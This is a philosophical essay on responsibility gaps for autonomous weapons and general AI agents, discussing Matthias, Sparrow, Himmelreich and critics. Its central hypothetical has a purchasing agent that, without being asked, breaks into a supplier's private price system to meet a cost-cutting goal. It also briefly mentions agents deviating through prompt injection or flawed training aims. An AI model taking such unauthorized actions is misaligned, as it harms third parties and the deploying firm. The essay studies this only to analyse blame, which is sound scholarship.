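# Responsibility gaps: from autonomous weapons to general AI agents

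## Responsibility, its gaps, and what AI agents do

A responsibility gap arises when a machine does harm for which no one is responsible, though a person who had done the same thing would be. The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term in 2004 for learning machines whose behaviour their makers cannot predict, and Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007. Lawyers and campaign groups often use "accountability gap" to mean much the same thing. Much of the later debate has been about war, where some philosophers hold that autonomous weapons create such gaps. Others deny it, either because a commander, a designer or a state is always responsible for the risk, or because the harm is an accident like any other. The debate now extends to civilian uses of general AI agents, software that is given a goal by a person and then chooses its own steps, using email, browsers, code and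 payments across many kinds of task.

*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) illustrates the worry with a commander who orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets. The drone mistakes a column of surrendering soldiers for a legitimate target and bombs them. A human controller who had picked that target would normally be responsible. But the commander did not pick it, and no one can sensibly blame a drone.

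### What "responsible" means

In everyday speech, "responsibility" has several meanings. It can mean a forward-looking duty, such as a lawyer's responsibilities to her client or a firm's responsibility to monitor the software it runs. It can also mean simply causing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion, but his ignorance puts his moral responsibility, or at least his blameworthiness, in doubt.

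The gap argument requires a backward-looking, moral sense of responsibility. Himmelreich describes this as something a person acquires through what she has done or brought about, which entitles others to react to her in certain ways. Following the philosopher David Shoemaker, he distinguishes three kinds. An act is attributable to a person when it reflects on her character or her commitments. She is answerable when others may rightly ask her to explain and justify what happened, and perhaps to apologise. She is accountable, or blameworthy, when she deserves resentment or censure. The man at the switch is only answerable. The explosion reveals nothing about his character and nobody should resent him for it, but the neighbours could fairly ask what he was doing there, and he would owe them a reply. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or exposure to a legal penalty, and it can exist without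 blame. A statute might make the owner of the building pay for the damage even though no one did anything wrong.

A claim that there is, or is not, a gap means little until one knows which kind of responsibility is missing. In *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the literature, Da Silva (2024) points out that showing someone to be answerable does not show that anyone is to blame. He also resists multiplying gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci count four, including people's inability to get reasons for decisions and the lack of a culprit. Da Silva objects that a remedy for one gap does not close the others. Rules that force developers to make their systems explainable may help the public get reasons without making anyone blameworthy. Similarly, a court can order someone to compensate the victim of a machine without settling the question of blame.

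### When a harm counts as a gap

Himmelreich found no definition in the literature that gave necessary and sufficient conditions, and proposed one for what he calls an important kind of responsibility gap. Such a gap exists if and only if:

1. a merely minimal agent does x;
2. no one is responsible for x; and
3. had x been the act of a human being, that human being would be responsible for x.

A "merely minimal agent" can form beliefs, decide and act, at least in the thin sense in which a driverless car decides to brake for a light, but it cannot be responsible for what it does. Himmelreich counts autonomous weapons and computer programs as merely minimal agents. More controversially, he also includes group agents such as companies.

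The conditions classify cases fairly well. A landslide that buries a house may leave no one responsible, but it creates no gap because a landslide is not an agent. There is also no gap in blame if a careful human could have done the same thing blamelessly. Dogs are a more awkward case. A dog that bites a stranger is a minimal agent, a person who did the same would be responsible, and the owner may have done nothing wrong. The definition counts this as a responsibility gap, yet hardly anyone objects to dogs for that reason. Himmelreich notices that his definition includes animals and concludes that it is an open question why gaps should trouble us at all. He assumes for the sake of argument that they do in the case of weapons.

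Da Silva defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that the leading theories can assign and the amount that, by strong intuition, someone ought to bear. A gap can therefore be partial. If a company made one small slip and its machine went on to do enormous damage, the company is responsible for something, but a large deficit may remain. Gaps in Himmelreich's sense are easier to deny, because a critic need only find one person who is responsible for the harm to any degree. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, would drop the notion of a responsibility gap altogether. They call it incoherent and say that it draws attention away from the real issue, which in their view is "control gaps".

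### Easy cases, hard cases and many hands

Much of the harm that machines do raises no puzzle about who is responsible. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), a survey of the debate on lethal autonomous weapons systems, gives two easy cases: an engineer who deliberately programs a weapon to target civilians, and an operator who sends one out on unlawful attacks. In both, someone has used a machine to commit a crime and is responsible for it. Cases where someone was careless are easy too. The hard cases are those where a machine causes harm that no human intended and no human was careless.

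A hard case is a responsibility gap only if no human involved is responsible on some other ground, and the dispute is largely about whether such a ground exists. Himmelreich suggests that a commander who controls the risk is responsible for having taken it, even though the machine determined which harm occurred.

The problem of many hands, which is older than autonomous machines, arises when many people contribute to a harm and it becomes hard to say which of them is responsible. The phrase reportedly comes from Dennis Thompson, who wrote about public officials, and Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to computing. Oimann describes a deeper form of the problem, in which we hold the group responsible by our sense of justice but cannot divide that responsibility among its members, even with perfect knowledge of who did what. She insists that this is not a responsibility gap, since the group remains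 responsible.

A case that Da Silva takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit shows why that last step matters. A ferry sank in the English Channel in March 1987, and nearly two hundred people drowned. The official inquiry found the operating company extremely sloppy in its checks and management, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault to bear a fitting penalty. Da Silva lists this as a possible gap. Under Oimann's distinction, it looks like a problem of many hands, with the company as the responsible party. Which description is right depends on whether a company can be a moral agent, and philosophers disagree about that.

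Some think that AI adds nothing new here. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap in AI reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether collectives can be responsible. Oimann observes that responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be divided among everyone involved, so numbers alone do not create a gap. If a gap can still arise when only one person is behind the machine, the problem of many hands cannot fully explain it.

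### General AI agents and the people behind them

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines one practically as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other companies' software or sending messages to other agents. An agent is general when its tasks are broad and its instructions are loose. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes systems that act on a broad description of a problem in ordinary language, with very little guidance.

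Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measured how independently its coding agent, Claude Code, worked in late 2025 and early 2026. The median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds. The longest stretches, the top 0.1%, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months, then shortened a little. New users let the agent run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns against 5%, so they were still supervising, but by stepping in when something looked wrong rather than approving each step. Among customers who build on Anthropic's models, 73% of actions appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. That figure deserves some caution because Claude itself did the classifying, the data come from one company, and software engineering made up nearly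 half of the activity. Sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few percent at most.

Newer figures point to more independence, at least in research work. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI estimates that by October 2026 agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March. The hours refer to the time a human would need, not how long an agent runs unattended, and the evaluation organisation METR gives the same warning about its own measure of task length in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. OpenAI also found that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

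An autonomous weapon has a much narrower range of action than a general AI agent. Oimann reports that it is usually understood as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such weapons may already be in use. A United Nations panel on Libya reported that a drone called the Kargu-2 may have hunted down retreating soldiers with no data link to an operator. Such a weapon can pick the wrong person, but the commander who deploys it knows that its purpose is to select targets and fire at them. A general agent can do whatever its tools allow, so it can cause kinds of harm that are not part of its task.

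Several parties are usually involved in what one agent does. Developers build the model and the agent, and these may come from different companies. The deployer puts the agent into use and gives it access to accounts and systems. The user gives it a task. Tool providers supply the software it acts through, such as a browser or a payment service. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that none of them has complete control over what the agent does. An agent may depart from its instructions because of errors, because its training gave it the wrong aims, or because a third party has planted instructions in something it reads (prompt injection).

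People still tend to treat the agent's owner as the responsible party. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that agents do not reliably behave as if they were accountable to their owner. It asks whether the fault in one incident lies with the agent that carried out a request or with the developers who let it run any command on the computer. Some agents may also have no traceable owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a possible agent that keeps running after its owner dies, or whose controller hides behind anonymous shell companies. Those cases are even harder, so it makes sense to begin with one where everyone involved is present and easy to find.

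### The purchasing agent

A forty-person firm buys an agent from an outside company and gives it access to email, a web browser and the firm's payments. An employee tells it to cut purchasing costs by 10%. Without being asked, the agent enters a supplier's private price system and disrupts it, and the supplier loses $1 million. Everyone took ordinary care. The developer tested the agent as careful developers do, the firm set it up as the seller advised, and the employee gave the kind of instruction managers routinely give human buyers.

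The story assumes that the firm took ordinary care, which is a large assumption. Experienced users routinely let agents run without approving each step, so it is not obvious what ordinary care requires of a small firm. Someone who thinks the firm was careless to give an agent access to its payments and a browser will find this an easy case that needs no philosophy. The example is useful to the extent that one can imagine the break-in happening even if the firm had taken every precaution anyone could reasonably ask.

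On that reading, the case fits Himmelreich's definition, except that it is unclear whether anyone is responsible for what the agent did. The agent is at most a minimal agent, and a human buyer who broke into a supplier's system on her own initiative would be to blame, even if she had been told to save 10%. Answerability seems the easiest kind of responsibility to assign, since the supplier can call the firm and demand an explanation, and few would think the demand misplaced. Blame is harder to assign because the employee asked for savings, the firm bought a product on the market, and the developer may never have heard of the supplier, though a court might still make one of them pay.

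The number of companies involved is only part of the difficulty. Suppose one self-employed programmer had built the agent, connected it to her own accounts and typed the instruction herself, with the same care at each stage. The supplier would know whom to contact, but it would still be unclear whether she deserved any blame for the break-in.

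## The argument that autonomous machines leave no one responsible

Whether that programmer deserves blame depends on how much control blame requires. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) holds that a person is responsible for something only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives based on them. He argues that the makers and operators of learning machines often have too little control to meet this condition, so blaming them for what the machines do would be unjust.

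### Losing control of a machine that learns

Ordinary machines raise no such difficulty, because an operating manual tells the buyer what a device does in normal use. Matthias thinks the manufacturer transfers control to the operator through the manual. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the device does something the manual does not cover. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. A man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

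Matthias accepts that sometimes no one is responsible. If a technician steering a vehicle on Mars loses it in a hole because of a sandstorm and the long radio delay, society bears the loss. He worries that learning machines will make such cases increasingly common. He imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. Even if the manufacturer had proved that waiting times would approach the best possible overall, it could not have predicted or prevented that wait. It also could not have removed the error before selling the system, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors to learn.

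Makers lose control of their machines by degrees. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct it. Someone who trains a neural network cannot read what it has learned and has to infer it from tests. If the network keeps learning in use, those tests go out of date. An agent that acts far from its maker may do harm that the maker learns about only much later.

However, a manufacturer does know how often its lifts go wrong. Matthias replies in a footnote that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, errors are still possible, so the figure does not help to settle who is responsible. This is the weakest step in his argument. A driver who speeds through a village cannot predict whom he will hit, but we still blame him because he knew the danger. To excuse the lift maker, Matthias also needs to show that it was reasonable to sell a lift that sometimes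 errs. He partly supports this by saying that society cannot do without such machines, and he accepts that a maker who hides the dangers may be to blame for selling them.

### Sparrow's elimination argument

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) considers each candidate for responsibility in turn. In his example, an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender, whereas Himmelreich's drone bombs such soldiers by mistake. The aircraft has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, but none that could justify the killing. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge.

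Sparrow holds the programmers responsible if they were negligent. Otherwise he gives them two excuses. They may have warned the military that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever deploys it takes on the responsibility. Also, the more a system learns from experience, the less its choices reflect what its programmers predicted or encouraged. Holding them responsible for those choices would be like holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

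The commander is harder to rule out as the person responsible. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible if a shell lands off target, because he accepted that risk. Sparrow grants that the same reasoning may apply to autonomous weapons if "autonomous" means only that a weapon is sometimes unpredictable. But he takes the word to mean that the weapon chooses its own targets, so that the officer's orders influence its choices without determining them. If the machine really is choosing, Sparrow says, it is unfair to hold the officer responsible for the deaths it causes.

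This concession separates Sparrow from Matthias, who thinks unpredictability is enough to excuse the people behind a machine. For Sparrow, the commander is excused only if the machine makes a genuine choice. Someone who doubts that current weapons make such choices can accept all of Sparrow's reasoning and still hold the commander responsible.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. According to Sparrow, being responsible means being an appropriate target of praise or blame, and therefore of reward or punishment. We could lock up a robot, dock its wages or destroy it, but this would punish it only if it suffered in a way that moved us as human suffering does. A robot that suffered like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human soldier would still put a person at risk.

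Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but do not understand enough to deserve punishment. The comparison gives his argument less support than it seems to, because most people would blame an officer who sent children into battle for the killings that followed. A defender of Sparrow can reply that the officer is to blame because using child soldiers is wrong in itself, whereas using autonomous weapons has not been shown to be.

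Sparrow adds a principle of just war, that it must be possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons. He says that killing people when no one will answer for their deaths treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that accidents happen in war and that occasionally no one is responsible, but he objects to a weapon whose nature makes this typical. An army that uses one must either hold no one responsible for the deaths or punish officers for things they could not control.

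Roff (2011), in *Command Responsibility and Lethal Autonomous Robots*, draws a similar conclusion from the law that holds commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes. She imagines a war in 2034 in which several American robots rewrite their mission objectives and fire on civilians. The law requires that a commander had knowledge and control, and she argues that the way learning machines work rules out both. She also rejects strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, because she thinks it would ruin the doctrine of command responsibility. Her robots are an extreme case, though. A commander who knew that they could rewrite their own objectives arguably knew enough not to deploy them.

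### Four gaps and a desire for punishment

These arguments are mainly about blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that blame is only one of four kinds of responsibility that can be missing. The table applies their distinctions to the purchasing agent.

| Gap | What is missing | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | No one intended or could have foreseen the break-in |
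| Moral accountability | People able to explain their actions to each other | The employee cannot tell the supplier why the agent entered its system |
| Public accountability | Public bodies able to explain their actions to citizens | No such gap for a private firm, but a town council using the same agent would owe its residents an explanation |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | A gap if no one at the firm thought that watching the agent was part of the job |

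Da Silva's point that a remedy for one gap need not close the others holds here too. A complete record of the agent's steps might explain the break-in afterward without showing that anyone could have predicted it. If the firm always had to pay for damage, it could treat the payments as a running cost, and the rule would not apply to dangerous practices that happened to do no damage. Some remedies address more than one gap. If an army teaches a commander the limits of a weapon, he is better able to prevent harm, and it becomes fairer to blame him if he deploys the weapon regardless, but his training doesn't give the victims an explanation.

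Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, adds a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone for a harm but no one deserves it. When someone harms us, we look for a culprit who deserves punishment. People will keep looking as robots do more of the harm, but the robots are unlikely to deserve punishment and there may be no one else who does. Danaher thinks this gap is much harder to close than those discussed before it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also cite him on the danger that people will settle for a scapegoat. How much the gap matters depends on whether the desire for retribution is a good guide to what is right. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) offers a debunking argument against the intuitions behind that desire. The desire is also probably weaker when a supplier loses a million than when someone dies.

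### Agents that do not learn in use

Many general AI agents do not fit Matthias's description of a learning machine. Their developer trains a language model and then fixes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. These weights do not change during use, whereas Matthias's lift kept learning. A developer who can test a finished model before release might therefore seem to have the control that the lift maker lacked.

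The developer still cannot read what the model has learned or test every situation the agent will meet. Matthias attributed part of the loss of control to the number of users and situations a machine encounters, although he thought the problem worse for machines that keep learning. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, describes a similar idea from the legal scholar Neha Jain, who calls a robot "emergently" autonomous if its behaviour depends on unpredictable sensor data and on reasoning with probabilities. Her definition also mentions learning, but much of the unpredictability comes from the robot's surroundings. For a purchasing agent, the equivalent of sensor data is whatever it reads in emails and on websites, some of it written after the developer tested the agent.

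Long sequences of actions make an agent's behavior harder to predict. Suppose that at each step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent does something its developer did not anticipate, and that the steps are independent. The chance of at least one unanticipated action is about 1% over 10 steps and about 63% over 1,000. In Anthropic's usage data, the longest periods in which agents run unattended are long enough for many steps. Instructions also vary in how much they specify, and one like "cut purchasing costs by 10%" leaves nearly every decision to the agent.

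An agent's behaviour can also change while its model's weights stay fixed. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* distinguishes the underlying model from agents that run for a long time, remember past interactions and adapt. Such an agent may treat a supplier differently in June because of something it recorded in January. But if its memory is ordinary text, the firm can read and correct it, which Matthias's trainer could not do with a neural network.

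So a general agent can be unpredictable in the way Matthias's argument requires without learning in his sense. His point about manuals applies even better to general agents. No seller can list everything such an agent does in normal use, because people buy it for tasks the seller has not thought of. The break-in is therefore hard to classify as a defect or as a result the firm accepted. If the seller had promised that the agent would never enter another company's system without permission, the break-in would be a defect, but a seller cannot write such a promise for every harm in advance.

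A developer may foresee the kind of thing agents will do without being able to predict which agent will do what, or to whom. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* has already described agents that depart from their instructions, so a developer in 2026 can hardly claim it never considered the possibility. Whether being unable to predict the specific act excuses anyone depends on whether people are responsible for risks they knowingly create. Those who say that commanders control the risk believe that people are.

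Sparrow's other premises need more adjustment. The employee chose the goal and the agent chose the means, so one can ask, as with Sparrow's weapon, whether the machine made a genuine choice. If it did not, the firm looks like the artillery officer. Keeping a person in charge may not settle the matter, because Sparrow notes that a pilot who relies on a computer to identify enemies can fire on false information. An employee who approves a purchase after reading the agent's own summary is in a similar position. Shutting the agent down would not punish it in Sparrow's sense. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests that courts might seize the funds of an agent that has no owner, but that would compensate for harm without causing the suffering that Sparrow thinks punishment requires.

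His principle of just war has no obvious civilian counterpart. The supplier is entitled to an explanation and perhaps to its money, but many accepted commercial activities sometimes cause losses that are no one's fault. Even if no one is responsible for the break-in, it does not follow that firms should stop using purchasing agents. The case for stopping would be stronger for an agent that could kill someone.

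### The purchasing agent's longer list

Sparrow had to rule out three candidates for responsibility. In the purchasing agent's case there are at least six: the company that trained the model, the company that built the agent, the suppliers of its browser and payment tools, the firm, the employee and the agent itself. If someone had planted instructions in a page that the agent read, that person would clearly be to blame.

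Some of the six are easy to rule out. The browser worked as it should, the employee asked for savings without expecting a crime, and no one can punish the agent. That leaves the two developers and the firm, and Sparrow's reasons do not excuse all three at once. He excuses programmers who warned the buyer, but a warning only moves responsibility to the buyer. If the seller told the firm that the agent might enter other companies' systems, the firm knew the risk when it went ahead. If the seller gave no warning, the firm has a good excuse, and the seller has to show that it could not have foreseen the danger. His reasons rule out everyone only if neither the seller nor the firm knew or should have known of the danger, or if both knew and could reasonably take the risk without having to answer for the result.

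A longer list of candidates makes the argument harder to complete, because it must rule out each one. If each exclusion had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, three would all be right about 73% of the time and six about 53%. But most of the exclusions rest on the same claim, that no one could foresee or control what the agent did, so they are likely to be right or wrong together.

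The longer list of parties also makes it easier to believe that no one is responsible, because each can point to the next and each contribution looks small beside a loss of $1 million. This is the problem of many hands again, and it does not show that no one is responsible. Oimann also cautions critics that showing a developer had duties when it designed a system does not show that it is responsible for what the system later did in someone else's hands.

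The self-employed programmer has no buyer to warn and no one else to blame. She is blameless only if she could not foresee or control what the agent did, or if the risk was a reasonable one to take.

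## The reply that commanders control the risk

Himmelreich believes that a commander who sends out an autonomous drone can be responsible for what it does, even though the drone picks the target. Other philosophers try to avoid a responsibility gap by holding developers, politicians or even the weapon responsible instead. The argument for a gap assumes that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons do harm. Himmelreich rejects this assumption. He had already argued in *Agency as difference-making* (2015) that responsibility requires causation, so it was natural for him to look for the commander's control in the difference that an order makes.

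### When someone controls an outcome

Himmelreich's name for this kind of control is robust tracking control. A commander has it over an outcome if two things are true in all relevantly similar situations:

1. if the commander gives the order, the outcome occurs; and
2. if the commander does not give the order, the outcome does not occur.

A working light switch gives someone this kind of control over a lamp. The lamp comes on if she presses the switch and stays dark if she doesn't, and the same would be true tomorrow. The idea of tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to explain knowledge. Roughly, a person knows something if she would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false.

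On philosophers' standard account, a sentence such as "if the commander gave the order, the drone would hit the school" is true whenever he gives the order and the drone hits the school, even if the hit was a one-in-a-million fluke. Himmelreich also asks what would have happened in similar situations, so the commander does not count as controlling the fluke.

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish regulative control, which includes the power to bring about something else instead, from guidance control, which a person can have over an act she could not have avoided. They think guidance control is enough for responsibility, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven model their account of meaningful human control on it. Himmelreich models his test on regulative control, which is stricter, so critics cannot object that the test is too easy to pass.

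He offers the test only as a sufficient condition, so someone who fails it may still have control of another kind. The test also doesn't depend on what the commander ordered. Suppose a commander tells a drone to protect a village, and drones of that model reliably destroy the villages they are told to protect. By this test, the commander controls the destruction, although he ordered the opposite.

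### Reliable errors and erratic ones

The drone that bombs the surrendering soldiers could have gone wrong in two ways. Suppose first that it has a fixed flaw and always mistakes a column of people walking with raised arms for an attack. In a place like this, it will bomb the column unless the commander keeps it on the ground. He passes the test and controls the bombing, although he did not pick the target and would have been horrified by it. So a commander can have control even when a machine selects the target.

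Now suppose that the drone's choice depends on small things such as dust, the angle of the sun and the order in which it scans the ground. In some similar situations it bombs this column, in others it bombs a truck, and in others it flies home without firing. Two descriptions of what happened then come apart:

- Outcome A: the drone bombs this column.
- Outcome B: the drone bombs this column, or some other target, or nothing.

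The commander does not control A, since the same order often leads to something else. Himmelreich's claim is that he controls B.

A drone in its hangar also bombs nothing, so B as stated would occur without any order, and the commander would fail the second half of the test. Himmelreich avoids this by making deployment part of each possibility, so that "nothing" means that the drone goes out and does not fire. But then controlling B is little more than controlling whether the drone flies, whereas B is morally interesting because of which possibilities it includes and how likely each one is.

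Suppose that one drone patrol in fifty ends in an attack on people who have surrendered, and that no such attack would happen if the drone stayed on the ground. The commander controls the risk in the sense that he can choose between a 2% chance of an attack and no chance, even though he cannot choose which patrol will end in one.

### Random Killing and the trilemma

It is not obvious why controlling B should make anyone responsible for A, which is what the victims suffered. Himmelreich uses a case he calls Random Killing, in which a killer acts so that one of two people will die and chance determines which one. Victim 1 dies. The killer controlled whether someone would die but not whether it would be victim 1, and no one would accept that lack of control as an excuse. Himmelreich adds that hoping for victim 2's death would not excuse the killer either, because a person can be responsible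 for an outcome that contradicts her intention.

The case creates a trilemma, three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she controls it.
2. The killer does not control whether victim 1 dies.
3. The killer is responsible for the death of victim 1.

The same three claims arise for the commander and the surrendering column, and philosophers disagree about which to give up.

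Those who believe in moral luck reject the claim that responsibility requires control. They think people can be responsible for outcomes that chance decided. If two drivers speed through a village and only one hits a child, that driver is responsible for more. On this view, the commander can be responsible for the bombing without controlling it. Others reject the claim because they think responsibility depends more on a person's judgement and response to reasons than on what she could choose or prevent.

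Tracing theories offer a related reply. A drunk driver may have no control when he crashes, but we trace his responsibility back to when he could still have left the car at home. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this indirect blame and point out that it can pass from one agent to another. Someone who sabotages another person's car, for example, may be to blame for the crash that follows. In the same way, blame for what a machine does may go back to an engineer or a regulator who was not present. A defender of the gap could object that this makes the commander's responsibility only derivative. Himmelreich answers that, on a tracing theory, all responsibility is derivative, so the objection has little to do with autonomous weapons.

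Someone who thinks guidance control is enough can instead deny that the killer lacks control. Himmelreich grants that the commander seems to control A itself in this weaker sense.

Internalists reject the remaining claim, that the killer is responsible for the death. They hold that we are responsible only for what goes on inside us, such as our choices and attitudes, and not for outcomes. The killer is then responsible for choosing to kill, whoever dies, and the commander for choosing to send the drone. This view also rules out a gap in Himmelreich's sense, because such a gap exists only if a human who had done the same thing would be responsible for it. If internalists are right, a human who bombed a target would be responsible for deciding to bomb it but not for the bombing.

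Himmelreich does not choose among these views. He agrees with internalists that the search for the exact object of a person's responsibility is somewhat beside the point, but he thinks people can be responsible for more than their attitudes. In his view, the killer is responsible because he controls a range of outcomes. Himmelreich also denies relying on luck, and does not claim that a commander whose drone happens to kill is more responsible than one whose drone does not. This may disappoint the relatives in Sparrow's argument, who want someone to answer for these particular deaths.

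Ordinary weapons provide the best support for Himmelreich's position. A rifleman who hits nine times out of ten does not strictly control whether a particular enemy dies, since in some similar situations the bullet misses. People still hold someone responsible when it hits. If a lack of control over the particular outcome created responsibility gaps, ordinary weapons would have created them long before autonomous weapons existed.

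The comparison with the killer is weak in one respect, because he wanted someone to die. A failed rescue is closer to the commander's position. Suppose that an officer sends a team to free two hostages, knowing that one may die in the attempt, and one does. The officer controlled the risk just as the killer did. He may owe the family an explanation, but hardly anyone would blame him if the attempt was worth making. He differs from the killer in his reason for taking the risk, which the test for control leaves out. The drone commander's case falls somewhere between these two, and showing that he controlled the risk is not enough to settle how much he is to blame.

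### What Himmelreich leaves open

Himmelreich discusses only the control condition for responsibility, not the knowledge condition. But a person can have control over a harm without being blameworthy for it. If a man flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect, he passes the test for robust tracking control, yet nobody should blame him. A commander who had no reason to think that his drone might attack surrendering soldiers could offer the same excuse.

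Himmelreich also gives no sufficient condition for responsibility. He removes one reason for thinking that commanders are not responsible, but he does not show that they are. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks challenge the idea of a gap differently, by objecting to the comparison between a machine and a human adult in Himmelreich's definition of a gap. They argue that a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a young child, and no one looks for a missing share of blame when a young child breaks something. Their objection removes the expectation that someone must bear as much blame as a human bomber would, but it does not change what the commander is responsible for.

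He also leaves "relevantly similar situations" undefined, as philosophers who use such tests usually do, and the verdict can depend on the definition. If a situation counts as similar only when the dust and sunlight are the same, even an erratic drone may do the same thing every time, and the commander controls the bombing of this column, but if similar situations include other days and weather, the commander does not. It seems fairest to count the situations that the commander could not tell apart when he gave the order, but this brings knowledge back into a test that was supposed to be about control.

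Himmelreich also assumes that the areas in which commanders give orders do not overlap. If two officers each send a drone to the same village and either drone alone would destroy it, neither officer can prevent the destruction by holding back, so neither passes the test. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it is a problem for most accounts that define control or causation by what would have happened otherwise. Himmelreich further restricts his claim to commanders who could really have chosen not to deploy, and to cases where deploying carried a risk of harm that holding back did not.

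Sparrow's remaining worry is that a weapon which makes real choices cuts the officer off from the result. Oimann notes that subordinates in any hierarchy have some freedom to decide, which weakens the causal link between an order and its result, but that moral responsibility still flows up the chain of command. Legal standards for this link are stricter, since, as Spadaro points out in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, control over a subordinate is of a different kind from control over a weapon. The difference does not matter for Himmelreich's test, which requires only that the outcome depend on the order.

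### The manager and her agent

These limits matter more for the purchasing agent, partly because it is unclear who the commander is. Himmelreich counts companies as merely minimal agents, so on his view the forty-person firm cannot be responsible for anything. The commander has to be a person, perhaps the manager who bought the agent and decided what it could use.

Outcome A is now that the agent enters the supplier's price system. Outcome B is that the agent does something its access allows. The manager controls B, because the agent will do something its access allows if she puts it to work and nothing if she does not.

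The commander faces a short list of possible outcomes, most of them bombings. He does not know which will occur, but he knows what kind of thing he may have to answer for. The manager's list includes a cheaper paper supplier, a rude email, a contract that no one wanted, a leak of confidential prices, a break-in and a week in which little happens. She does control this range of outcomes, but she would control it just as much if the agent had done its job perfectly. Telling the supplier that she controlled this range therefore tells it only that she put the agent to work.

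Besides intending harm, the killer differs from the manager in the range of outcomes he made possible. Every outcome in his range is a wrongful death, so whoever is responsible for the range is responsible for a wrongful death, whichever victim dies. Most outcomes in the manager's range are harmless or useful. Being responsible for a range makes someone responsible for a wrong only if the range contains enough wrongs, or serious enough ones, to give that person a reason not to make those outcomes possible.

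The case of a human buyer supports the same point. If the manager hires a human buyer, he may save money or break into the supplier's system. If she hires no one, neither will happen. She controls that range of outcomes too, yet if he breaks in we blame him, and we don't blame her unless she was careless. So controlling the range cannot be what makes a person blameworthy. A defender of Himmelreich can reply that the buyer is there to take the blame, and that when a machine replaces him the manager is the nearest person left. But being the nearest person left is a poor reason to blame anyone, as Sparrow's defenders would point out.

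### When someone else would have done it

The test also requires that the harm would not occur if the person held back. In war, a commander's decision to keep a drone on the ground often prevents the harm. A manager's decision not to use an AI agent may make much less difference, because many firms can buy the same agent.

Suppose the supplier has 500 customers that all use this agent, and each agent independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking in each year. The chance that at least one breaks in during a given year is about 39%. If one firm gives up its agent, the chance falls by about 0.06 of a percentage point, so no single manager has much control over whether the supplier suffers a break-in. A developer that withheld the agent from all 500 customers would remove the whole risk, provided that no rival sold an agent with the same fault. The developer therefore has most of the control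 over the supplier's overall risk, although it doesn't decide whether any particular firm buys the agent.

The manager should not take too much comfort from these figures, because she still controls whether her own agent breaks in, and the supplier will call her about that break-in. "Someone else would have done it" is also a familiar bad excuse. The two officers at the village both fail Himmelreich's test, yet neither is innocent. The test is only a sufficient condition for responsibility, so failing it does not show that a person is not responsible. Where many people would have deployed the same agent, his argument gives no reason to hold any one of them responsible, and the reason has to come from elsewhere.

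The restriction to people with a real choice causes a similar difficulty. The employee who typed the instruction may have had no choice if the firm required the agent's use. The manager could have refused the agent, but only by keeping a human buyer, who might also have broken in. If human buyers do so once in 2,000 years of work and the agent once in 1,000, she controls the added risk of 1 in 2,000 per year. If the agent is safer than a human buyer, using it lowers the risk, and Himmelreich's restricted claim no longer covers her. Commanders can face the same problem when the alternative to a drone is a nervous young soldier with a rifle.

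### When the order comes from elsewhere

An autonomous weapon normally receives its mission from someone with the authority to give it, but general agents take instructions from many sources. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* lists the system prompt (standing instructions, usually written by a developer or deployer), the user's prompt, text the model itself generates, and input from tools, sensors and other agents. This makes it hard to identify the order on which the outcome depends.

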